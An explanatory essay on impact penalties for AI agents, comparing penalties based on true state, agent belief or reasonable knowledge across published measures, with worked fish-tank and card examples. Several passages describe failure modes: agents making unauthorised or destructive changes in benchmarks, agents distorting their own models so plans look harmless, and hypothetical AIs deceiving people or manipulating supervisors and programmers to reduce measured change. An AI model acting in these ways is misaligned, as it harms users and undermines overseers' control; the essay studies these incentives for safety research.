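# Should an AI's impact penalty depend on what it believes or on what is true?

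## What is an impact penalty, and whose picture of the world can it use?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world relative to a baseline. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. AI safety researchers proposed the penalty to guard against side effects, which are changes that the task did not need and nobody asked for. Computing it requires comparing two pictures of the world, one with the agent's action and one without. Those pictures can be based on the facts, on what the agent believes, or on what it would have believed if it had taken reasonable care to find out. These three options can produce very different penalties when the agent does not know what it is about to damage.

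### Side effects, and why designers do not simply list them

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward does not mention the vase, so a robot that is working correctly will knock it over if that gives even a tiny advantage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) studies side effects that, by definition, would still occur if the agent pursued its stated reward perfectly.

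Deployed machines do this too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust.

Software agents now provide many more cases. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless-looking requests, each paired with a hidden test for one kind of damage. One request was for a script that would append one file to another without adding the same material again on a later run. An agent prevented the repetition by emptying the file being copied. Current agents completed about 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the damage. These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary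 use, because every task in the set had already led a weaker agent to cause the same harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for office work with email, calendars and support tickets. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, agents changed something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that met the user's goal. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%, which is probably the better guide to side effects in the sense meant here.

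A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent can cause many other kinds of harm, such as shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and the list has no obvious end. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) add in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the list has to grow with the agent's power. A designer who forbids killing people soon has to forbid imprisoning them, and then making them unhappy or less free.

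Lindner and colleagues explain why a penalty on change might stand in for the list. They split the reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The second part has to cover whatever should stay as it is. But people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. A penalty on large changes therefore approximates this second part, though only roughly, because it also counts changes that people would welcome or never notice.

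### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show why a weight works better than a flat ban. An agent that breaks a vase by walking through it on its way across a room makes an irreversible change, but so does an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the reward for the omelette is still larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

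Finding a suitable weight is harder than it looks in the example. Designers could start with μ so large that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of weights at which the agent is both useful and safe may be very narrow, or may not exist. They also cap u but not R, so that a large enough disruption outweighs any success. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a trade-off of this kind by assuming that the agent will learn its true objective only later. The agent then does best by balancing its provisional reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks.

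The term R requires a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna and colleagues show that the obvious baseline, the world as the agent found it, can create bad incentives. Suppose a dish of sushi is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This incentive disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But with that baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the outcome at each step with what would have followed had the agent skipped only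 its latest action.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, and they imagine an unreliable wire in the power switch so that this event has a small but real probability. For some agents, inaction is not a safe reference. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Some version of inaction is still the usual choice. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of agents' actions, uses one to decide which actions have side effects. An action has side effects if it changes the probabilities for some designated outside system, such as a ledger or a database, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo it.

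### State, observation and belief

The true state is how the world actually is, whether or not anyone observes it. In the small grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues the agent receives the full state at every step, so the question of whose picture to use never comes up. Agents elsewhere receive observations: a camera image, the output of a command, the text of an email. From these an agent forms a belief, which in this literature means a set of probabilities over the possible states. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definition:

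b(s) = Pr(the state is s, given the history so far)

where the history contains everything the agent has observed and done. A new observation changes the belief by Bayes's rule, which shifts probability towards the states that made the observation likely. The part of the system that produces these probabilities is its estimator.

Real agents only approximate this. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for language-model agents because they store guesses from noisy observations as settled facts, which throws the uncertainty away. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings held on to false beliefs after their observations had contradicted them, and when the researchers corrected the beliefs by hand, the agents succeeded more often. So there can be a gap between belief and state even when the evidence is in front of the agent.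 (The beliefs that matter here are the agent's own; where an agent changes what other people believe, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, treat that as a kind of side effect in itself, which is a different matter.)

### The fish tank

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 for draining a tank of murky water. There is a 0.1 probability that the tank contains fish, which draining would kill, and their deaths would count as a harm of 1. The robot can check for fish first, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.02. Suppose also that μ is 1 and the baseline is the tank left alone. The loss of the water counts as 0, since removing it is the task.

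A true-state penalty depends on whether the robot actually killed any fish. It is 1 if the robot drained a tank with fish in it and 0 if there were no fish. The robot's beliefs at the time don't affect the penalty, so a robot that looked carefully but missed a fish gets the same penalty as one that never looked.

A belief-based penalty depends on the harm the robot believed it was doing. If it drains the tank without looking, the penalty is 0.1 whether or not anything dies. If it looks, sees fish and drains the tank anyway, the penalty is 1. If it looks and the tank is clearly empty, the penalty is zero. The South Korean vacuum cleaner would presumably have received no penalty either, because it believed it was removing dust.

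The remaining standard is a reasonable-knowledge penalty, which uses the belief the robot would have held after making the inquiries it ought to have made. If those inquiries include a look that lowers its score by 0.02, a robot that drains the water without looking gets the same impact penalty as if it had looked, which is 1 if a look would have shown fish. If the fish were in a pipe where no reasonable inspection would have found them, the penalty reflects only the small probability of fish that a proper inspection would have left, even though the fish died. Someone has to decide which inquiries the robot ought to have made, and the other two standards don't require that decision.

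The standards differ in what they penalize, and therefore in whether learning something changes the penalty. Under the true-state penalty, looking for fish changes the robot's estimate of the penalty for draining but not the penalty itself, which depends on whether the fish are there. Under the belief-based penalty, looking changes the penalty from 0.1 to either 1 or 0. Under the reasonable-knowledge penalty, looking doesn't change the penalty if the robot should have looked anyway, because the penalty already assumes that it did. Whether a belief-based penalty gives the robot a reason not to look depends on how the penalty uses the robot's beliefs.

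### Two ways to compute a penalty from beliefs

An expected-change penalty goes through the states that the agent considers possible. For each one it takes the distance between the outcome of acting and the outcome of doing nothing, and then it averages those distances by the agent's probabilities:

R = Σ b(s) · d(outcome from s if the agent acts, outcome from s if it does nothing)

A belief-distance penalty does the averaging first. The agent makes one overall forecast on the supposition that it acts and another on the supposition that it does nothing, and R is the distance between the two forecasts:

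R = D(forecast if the agent acts, forecast if it does nothing)

Naiff and Goel (2023) define an expected-change penalty in *Low-impact agency*, while Armstrong and Levinstein's first proposed measure is a belief-distance penalty.

The two penalties can give very different results. Suppose a robot shuffles a face-down deck of 52 cards that somebody else has already shuffled. A thorough shuffle moves an average of 51 cards to new positions, whatever their original order, so if d counts displaced cards, the expected-change penalty is close to its maximum. But the belief-distance penalty is zero, because the robot considers every order equally likely whether or not it shuffles. Zero seems right for a deck of cards. Now suppose the robot instead shuffles unlabelled medicine bottles on a hospital shelf, whose order the nurse knows by heart and the robot does not. The belief-distance penalty is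 still zero, which is plainly wrong in this case.

In the fish tank example, the two penalties agree if D is the plain difference in probability. Draining the tank can only turn live fish into dead ones, so no opposite changes cancel out in the forecast, and a robot that has not looked receives a penalty of 0.1 under either. If D is the squared difference, the penalty based on the forecast is 0.01 and the two no longer agree.

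### What the agent chooses by, and who does the computing

Even under a true-state penalty, an agent can only choose by its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out the usual model, in which the agent cannot see the state directly, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A robot that faces a true-state penalty and has not looked into the tank therefore has to estimate the penalty for draining it, and its estimate is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The expected-change penalty would also be 0.1, so the two are indistinguishable while the robot deliberates. They differ in the penalty finally applied, and so in what an agent could gain by distorting its own estimates. More generally, Amodei and colleagues note that any objective about the true state has an equivalent one written in terms of actions and observations, though it is often too complicated to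 use.

It also matters who computes the penalty, and when. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the agent computes the penalty R itself, with its own estimator, as part of deciding what to do. Naiff and Goel think any agent in the real world will have to do the same, since no agent has access to the true workings of the universe. The agent will then use an imperfect model to estimate both the baseline and the deviation from it. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to alter its model until its plans look harmless.

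Designers can instead compute the penalty during training and include it in the agent's reward, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their grid worlds. People who run a simulated fish tank know whether it holds fish, so they can subtract 1 for dead ones even if nothing the robot observed revealed the fish. Klassen and colleagues observe that the reward functions in common use depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. Such checks are practical wherever the designers control the environment. Chen and colleagues run their harm tests on the final state of the machine and hide them from the agent, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* replays the agent's recorded changes to see what they did. Both use the results to grade agents, but the same checks could supply a training reward.

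Training on the true state does not improve what the robot can observe. A robot that keeps draining murky tanks without looking will incur the penalty about one time in ten, and it cannot tell those tanks from the others. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this among the open problems of the field. When an agent works from beliefs, feedback about a side effect is tied to a belief instead of a definite state, so the same belief can receive contradictory feedback. The agent's behavior then depends on how the training method combines those signals. If it averages them, the robot learns to assign a penalty of 0.1 to draining a murky tank without looking.

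## What do the published impact measures compute their penalties on?

Some published impact measures compare the agent's own forecasts of the world with its action and without it. Others compare states of the world, but in settings where the agent sees the whole state and so has no hidden facts to be wrong about. None of the main proposals applies a penalty based on the true state to an agent that sees only part of the world, like the robot at the murky tank.

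### Forecasts of many variables

Anything an agent does or refrains from doing changes the whole future at the level of atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein need a description of the world that leaves most of it out. A description of every particle would settle whether the agent was running. Its probability would therefore be zero either given that the agent runs or given that it doesn't, and comparing the two probabilities would be useless. They propose instead to describe a world by the values of a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a very capable agent, they would want millions or billions of variables, so diverse that the agent could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The list must exclude variables too closely tied to the agent, such as its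 own electricity consumption.

Let V be one complete set of values for the variables, and let X be the event that the agent comes on. The penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

where P(V | X) is the probability of V given X, and the maximum runs over every possible V.

Both terms are probabilities, so this is a belief-distance penalty. The variables only determine which differences count. Nobody has to measure the air pressure in Dhaka, because the agent supplies the probabilities as its best estimate. The variables can even be defined loosely. For example, a designer could define the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, but the agent could still compare its forecasts of that noise.

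Because R is calculated from the agent's probabilities, its size depends on how well the agent can predict. Suppose there are only thirty variables with two values each, and the agent, knowing nothing about them, gives each of the roughly one billion combinations the same probability, about one in a billion. If a plan would fix ten of the variables for certain, each combination still possible under the plan has a probability of about one in a million, so R is about 0.000001. If the agent could predict all thirty variables perfectly, a plan that changed just one would give an R of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work too. One such version, half the sum of the differences over all combinations, does much better in this example, giving about 0.999 for the plan that fixes ten variables.

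Armstrong and Levinstein think the agent's limited foresight helps. If the agent has trouble predicting a variable, perhaps because the process behind it is chaotic, its two probabilities are likely to be close. They expect this to separate small accidental effects, which the agent cannot foresee, from the large deliberate ones that the penalty is for. That is reasonable for chaotic effects, but the two probabilities can also be close when the agent could have predicted the variable and has not looked into it.

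Naiff and Goel rewrite this measure in terms of states, which turns it into an expected-change penalty. They take the largest difference in any feature between the actual state and the baseline state, then average it over the possible outcomes. Unlike the original, this penalty requires an assumption about which outcome of acting goes with which outcome of doing nothing. Suppose tomorrow's air pressure in Dhaka will be high or low with equal probability, and the agent has no influence on it. If the designer assumes the same weather in both cases, the difference is zero. If the designer draws the weather separately for each case, the two differ half the time, and the agent gets a penalty of 0.5 (counting high against low as a difference of 1) even though it did nothing to the weather. The belief-distance penalty is zero under either assumption.

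Naiff and Goel add that the transition probabilities and features in their formula can be the agent's own estimates, in which case the formula gives the agent's belief about its impact. So whether the formula gives the actual impact or the agent's belief about it depends on whose model the designer uses.

### What a better estimator could detect

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how easily someone could later detect that the agent had ever run. They compare the agent to a resident of nineteenth-century London who left no record. If we cannot tell today, from all the available evidence, whether this person existed, then the person's impact is too small to distinguish from the world's random variation.

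The definition uses two estimators. P′ is the agent's real one, which has limited computing power. P is the same estimator without those limits. The penalty is

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | not X, b)| )

Here g stands for events in some future period, perhaps fifty years on, and b is background information from before the agent was switched on. E′ is an average under P′. The quantity being averaged is the difference the agent makes to an ideal estimator's forecast, so R is the agent's estimate of that difference. Because the absolute value is inside the average, the agent's uncertainty about P does not cancel out. If P′ is poor, R will be poor too.

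An ideal estimator with access to every event in the slice might always find some trace of the agent, however careful the agent had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give it a random fraction of the data and look for the smallest fraction at which the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other by an expected factor of ten. An agent that reorganises the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough. (The fraction rises as the agent becomes harder to detect, so an objective that subtracts impact would have to use it in reverse, for example as one minus the fraction.)

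P looks a little like the well-informed agent in a reasonable-knowledge penalty. But in this version, P draws on evidence from decades after the act, which no inquiry before the act could have produced.

Another of their measures replaces the list of variables with a large set of utility functions, meant to cover everything people might care about. R is then the largest change in the expected value of any of these functions from learning that the agent is on, whatever other facts one already knows. This again compares two expectations. The measure is close to the later attainable utility preservation, but it uses how good the future will be by each function rather than how good the agent could make it.

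### States that the agent can see

Krakovna and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions move it from one state to another. The agent sees the current state s at every step, and the penalty depends on d(s; s′), the deviation of s from a baseline state s′.

Their measure of deviation is built on reachability. Write reach(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. A simple measure of deviation would be 1 − reach(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible action, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all N states x:

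d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max( reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0 )

Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them, and the number of steps doesn't matter. While every vase is whole, the robot can bring about any combination of whole and broken ones. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, so the deviation from a baseline with all vases whole is 0.5. The deviation is 0.75 after two broken vases and 0.875 after three, so the penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds less.

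Since the agent sees the current state s, a penalty based on its belief about s is the same as one based on the truth. But nobody observes the baseline state s′, because the agent did act, so a model of the environment has to supply it. The model also has to predict later effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, comparing the states straight after the action would miss the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare what follows. Their definitions use the environment's true transition probabilities for both the baseline and these predictions. An agent in a real house would have to estimate those probabilities, so its penalty would depend partly on its beliefs even if it could see everything around it.

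The murky tank does not fit this model, because the state the robot receives would include the fish, leaving nothing to check. A designer could extend the measure to hidden fish in two ways. Computing d for each possible state and averaging the results by the robot's probabilities gives an expected-change penalty. Averaging the reachabilities first and then comparing the averages gives a belief-distance penalty. The formula for visible states gives no reason to prefer either method.

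### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP, in 2018. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals other than its task. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability is a measure of the same kind, with a separate goal of reaching each state. The formulas differ mainly in that AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also penalizes an agent for acquiring power.

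The original version contains no states. The agent has a history, which is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. It also has a model p, which gives the probability of each next observation. Each auxiliary goal u is a function that scores histories from 0 to 1, and Q_u is the highest expected score on u that the agent could still get, according to p. The penalty is

Penalty = Σ w_u · |E[Q_u if the agent does nothing] − E[Q_u if the agent acts]|

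where the w_u are fixed weights and p again supplies the averages. So the whole comparison comes from the agent's own model. And because the averaging happens before the subtraction, this is another belief-distance penalty, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel.

In the fish tank example, the penalty could use two auxiliary goals, each with a weight of one half: seeing live fish in the tank later, and seeing an empty tank. A robot that has not looked can expect a score of at most 0.1 on the first goal if it leaves the tank alone, and 0 if it drains it. It can get 1 on the second goal either way, since it could still drain the tank later. The penalty for draining is therefore half of 0.1, or 0.05. If the robot has looked and seen fish, the penalty is 0.5.

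Goals of this kind can only score what the agent observes. Fish living in a pipe that no camera can see into never appear in any history, so their deaths don't change any score unless they have an observable effect, such as a smell.

In grid worlds AUP takes another form, which Turner and colleagues write as

Reward = R_env(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

R_env is the reward for the task, and Q_i is the best return on the i-th of N auxiliary reward functions after taking action a in state s. The weight λ serves the same purpose as μ. The agent observes the true state s. In practice researchers use learned values for the Q_i, so the penalty can contain learning errors, but no errors about hidden facts. Turner's earlier experiments used randomly drawn auxiliary functions, and the agents still avoided irreversible changes while doing their tasks.

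Recent work in this line mostly still computes the penalty on the state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) computes it from Q-values at the current state and counts only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also defines its penalty on the state, but uses scores from outside evaluators instead of the agent's own values.

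### Turner's case against world state

Turner does not accept that AUP is about states. In a grid world, the state is what the agent observes, so a measure defined on observations unintentionally becomes a measure on states. He makes the general case in his 2019 essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*.

According to Turner, people who ask which things are impactful soon switch to the easier question of how different two states of the world are. He thinks they should ask why an event seems impactful to them. One state-based answer is that impact is a change in what objects are. Turner tests it against cases such as losing one's keys, being locked in a room or failing an important test, which can matter a great deal to a person but leave the objects around them much as they were. Naiff and Goel describe an opposite case, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth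 and this shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

Turner concludes that an event has an impact on someone to the extent that it changes how well they can get what they want. This requires some physical difference, but most physical differences don't matter. A measure based on this idea also requires less of the designer. A state-based measure needs a way to turn observations into probabilities over physical states, and a rule for which differences between states count and by how much. The original AUP only needs a model that predicts observations. It is less obvious why a random collection of goals should capture anything people care about. Turner answers that nearly every goal becomes easier for an agent that seizes resources and impossible for an agent that has been shut down.

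One reply is that AUP still needs an estimate of the state if its auxiliary goals are to protect the fish. Suppose an auxiliary goal is that the camera shows a live fish. The robot could achieve this equally well before and after draining the tank by holding a photograph in front of the lens. The attainable score is 1 in both cases, so the goal does not protect the fish. A goal that protects them has to refer to the fish themselves, and the robot must then work out from its observations whether there are any, so the robot's beliefs about the tank matter again. Turner's point about power may well hold for an agent that takes over a power station, but it does not help much with the fish, since the robot is about as powerful after killing them as before.

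A reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* defends state-based measures on different grounds. The reader argues that agents compare their internal representations of the world, not complete physical descriptions, and that a useful representation leaves out the air the agent pushes aside as it moves. But it also leaves out anything else the agent cannot perceive, which can include a poisonous gas.

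Another reader applies the question of belief and truth to people. An AI meant to preserve people's ability to get what they want could preserve either how well they expect to do or how well they would really do. Some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. If the AI preserves their expectations, it only has to keep them believing they can get this, so it has an incentive to deceive them. If it preserves how well they would really do, it has nothing to protect, because there are no ghosts. Turner agrees, and adds the case of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that preserves the estimate would distract them. He accepts that the formalism is not good enough to serve as an explicit objective, and says his method tries to get around this by penalising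 behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Turner and colleagues derive their trade-off between provisional reward and future ability from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which something relevant is hidden from the agent. In their model, the objective is hidden, but the agent sees the complete state of the world. Until a human reveals the true reward function, the agent has only a fixed set of probabilities over possible objectives. Turner and colleagues compare it to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and drives to a place within easy reach of many likely customers. The model doesn't address the problem of hidden fish, because a robot in it would see that the tank contains fish and would not know only whether anyone wanted them alive.

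If the human has the same probability p of revealing the objective at every step, the agent does best, until that happens, by maximising

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

The averages are over the possible objectives R, and V_R(s) is the best return on R the agent could get from state s. The first term represents provisional reward and the second represents future ability. The resulting problem involves only visible states, so it is far easier to solve than a general POMDP.

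This simplification would not carry over to hidden facts, because the robot at the tank can investigate them. In the model, the agent cannot learn anything about the objective before the human reveals it, so its probabilities never change and it never has to decide whether to investigate.

The formula resembles AUP, but Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP from it. They tested the idea in two grid worlds by revealing the objective at the tenth step, comparing an AUP agent with an ordinary reward-maximising agent on 1,000 random objectives. In a world with a crate that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 of them. In a world with a pacing human whom the agent should not bump into, it scored higher on only 493, and they could not explain the difference. The agents could see everything in both worlds, so the experiments did not test how an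 impact penalty works when facts are hidden.

### A measure for hidden states

In 2023 Naiff and Goel found little work on impact measures for agents with imperfect models of the world. They asked for versions in which the agent has to infer both the baseline and its impact from what it has observed. At least one later proposal, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), handles hidden state explicitly. It defines a penalty called Belief-AUP as part of a design for assistants that let people correct them and switch them off. In the basic version, the assistant and the human each get an observation but don't see the true state S, and the assistant can act, wait for approval or shut itself down.

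Let b be the assistant's belief before its move and b′ its belief afterwards. The penalty is

Belief-AUP = (1/k) · Σ |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

Each of the k auxiliary functions u_i gives the state a value between 0 and 1, based for instance on whether the off-switch still works. E_b and E_b′ are averages under the beliefs b and b′. Doing nothing is assumed to leave the world as it is, so b is also the forecast for the baseline. This is another belief-distance penalty. If the only auxiliary function is whether there are live fish, the penalty for draining is 0.1 if the robot has not looked and 1 if it has seen fish. Unlike the original AUP, this penalty can also count fish in the pipe, because its functions depend on the state and not on what the robot will observe.

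This definition can penalize the assistant for learning something, because b′ is its belief after seeing the human's reply, which can carry information. Suppose the robot asks whether it may drain the tank, and its owner, who knows about the fish, says no. If b′ takes account of what this reveals, the robot's probability that there are live fish rises from 0.1 to 1. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.9, although nothing has happened to the tank. Comparing two forecasts based on the same information would avoid this. In Nayebi's design the robot would still ask, because deferring to the human takes priority over everything else, including low impact.

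The design also uses different standards for truthfulness and impact. The truthfulness term depends on the true state. The assistant gets +1 if everything it says is true of the state and its observation, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the robot has looked carefully, missed a fish, and tells its owner that the tank is empty. It gets −1 for a false statement that it had good reason to believe. If it then drains the tank and kills the fish, the impact penalty is close to zero because the robot believed the tank was empty.

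Nayebi suggests that the penalty for language models could be a distance between internal representations. Extending this from short chats to agents that use tools for hours remains an open problem.

In these proposals, the choice between belief and state mostly follows from what the designers assumed the agent could see:

| Measure | What it compares | Belief or state | Source of the probabilities |
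|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained variables | Forecasts of the variables with the agent on and off | Belief | The agent |
| Undetectability | An ideal estimator's forecasts with the agent on and off | Belief about a better belief | The agent's estimate of the ideal estimator |
| Relative reachability | States within reach now and in the baseline | State, fully visible | The environment's true transition probabilities |
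| AUP on histories | Best expected scores on other goals | Belief | The agent's model of its observations |
| AUP on states | Best returns on other goals | State, fully visible | The environment, or values learned in it |
| Delayed objective (2022) | Readiness for different possible objectives | State, fully visible; belief about the objective | A fixed prior over objectives |
| Belief-AUP | Expected features of the state before and after the move | Belief | The assistant |

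## Why not penalise every change in the true state?

The argument for a true-state penalty is that the robot's beliefs don't change how much harm it does. If it kills the fish without knowing they are there, their owner still minds losing them just as much. A penalty that stands for harm should therefore be as large as if the robot had known.

A penalty on changes in the true state also gives the robot a reason to look into the tank. In the fish tank example, a robot that drains without looking can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it looks first and drains only an empty tank, it can expect 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.43, so it looks. It also can't do better by convincing itself that the tank is empty, because it still loses 1 if draining the tank kills fish.

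A true-state penalty can also correct bad estimates during training. Suppose a robot thinks that one murky tank in a hundred contains fish, when the true figure is one in ten. By its own estimate, looking is not worth 0.02, so it drains every tank without looking. Training on these true-state penalties will raise the estimate until looking is worthwhile. A penalty computed from the robot's beliefs would be 0.01 each time, as the robot expected, so the reward would not show that the estimate was wrong.

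All this requires someone to count the dead fish, and the audits or simulations that could do it have drawbacks. But a penalty on every change in the true state has problems even if the counting has no drawbacks.

### Small actions with large effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) repeats the standard example of chaos, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, there is no tornado. An impact penalty also compares the world with and without an action, so a penalty on changes in the true state would count the tornado as part of the butterfly's impact.

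Billiard balls show how quickly a tiny difference can grow. Suppose frictionless balls with a radius of 3 cm stand in a line, 60 cm apart, and a player's aim is off by 0.0001 degrees. The first ball hits the second slightly off-centre, and the second rolls away with an error about ten times as large (the distance between the balls divided by the diameter of a ball). Each further collision multiplies the error by about ten. After five collisions the error is about 10 degrees, so the ball misses the next one.

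Armstrong and Levinstein give an example with a person instead of the weather. On the morning of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, which is part of why he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should count as low impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. But a true-state penalty would count the whole difference between Alice's time in office and Bob's as the AI's impact. Krakovna made a similar point in 2019, that taking a different route to work may change which people are later born.

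### When every action gets the maximum penalty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about risks from advanced AI, argues that penalising every change in the true state could leave the agent with no effective penalty at all. If impact means the number of things an action affects, every action affects everything it can reach, since even a twitching thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on distant atoms. If impact means how far things move, chaos soon moves the air about as far as it can go whatever the agent does. Every plan then gets the maximum penalty, even one that steers the air to where the agent wants it, so the agent chooses between plans as if there were no penalty.

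Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* collects situations for checking whether a proposed method leads to the right behaviour. In one case, Chaotic Weather, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the centre normally, or bring on an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. The AI should obviously cool the centre normally, but doing so would rearrange the molecules of the atmosphere as much as bringing on an ice age would.

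Suppose normal cooling has a task score u of 0.8, the ice age 0.9 and doing nothing 0, and that R is 1 for either way of cooling and 0 for doing nothing. With a weight μ of 1, normal cooling comes to −0.2 and the ice age to −0.1, so the AI does nothing. The designers might then lower μ until the AI does something useful. Once μ falls below 0.9, the AI acts, but it brings on the ice age. It never cools the centre normally, because the ice age scores 0.1 more at every weight. Doing nothing may also be penalised. Yudkowsky notes that even an internal decision moves electrons, so an AI that thinks about the problem and then stays idle has also disturbed the air. If R is 1 for that as well, the ice age has the highest score at every weight.

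Testing might not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky expects an early AI to have a simple picture of the world, in which most actions don't affect most things. The penalty would then separate careful plans from careless ones. This would stop once the AI understood physics well enough to see that every plan disturbs everything, and by then it might be too capable for anyone to shut it down. Designers who compute the penalty themselves in a simulated world could be misled in a similar way, because a simple simulation, such as a grid world with a few vases, leaves out things like weather that every real action disturbs.

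### Reasons to control the surroundings

The AI could bring the penalty below its maximum if it found a way to keep the world from changing. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to paint cars and does so with tiny machines, which also quietly build a weather-control system. This system prevents the AI's later actions from disturbing the weather again, though it doesn't undo the disturbance the AI has already caused. People also cause change, so the AI might alter its programmers' minds to make them do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle.

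In another of Filan's cases, an AI receives one task a day from its supervisor. It works out that tomorrow's task will probably be something drastic, such as causing an ice age. It can wait for that task, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Manipulation leads to much less change. Filan believed that every published method would fail this case in its default form, but in the discussion afterwards he withdrew his argument that methods with a stepwise baseline, such as Krakovna's, would fail.

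The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a milder version in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Suppose people ask a low-impact AI for a material with bizarre properties that takes enormous amounts of energy to make. The AI will make as little of it as possible. If its owners want to build new industries on the material, the AI also has a reason to stop them, since those industries would change the world far more than the material itself.

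Belief-based penalties can create some of these incentives too, but penalising every change in the true state makes the incentives worse because it gives the AI much more to control.

### What a complete comparison would contain

Krakovna's greatest concern in 2019 was that impact measures in the real world would mostly respond to things people don't care about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of molecules. A room of 50 cubic metres contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air. If the position of each one counted as much as the life of a fish, killing all the fish in a tank would not noticeably change the total. So a usable penalty has to leave out almost all of the true state, and someone has to decide what to include.

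Nobody could measure every difference from the baseline anyway. Instruments can record only a small part of what happens after the agent acts, and nothing of the baseline. This hardly matters for a few dead fish, since it is easy to work out that they would have lived, but it is a serious problem for the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that chaos makes some predictions unreliable however intelligent the predictor is. There is presumably a fact about what the weather in Texas would have been without the butterfly, but if nobody could ever work it out, no designer can base a penalty on it.

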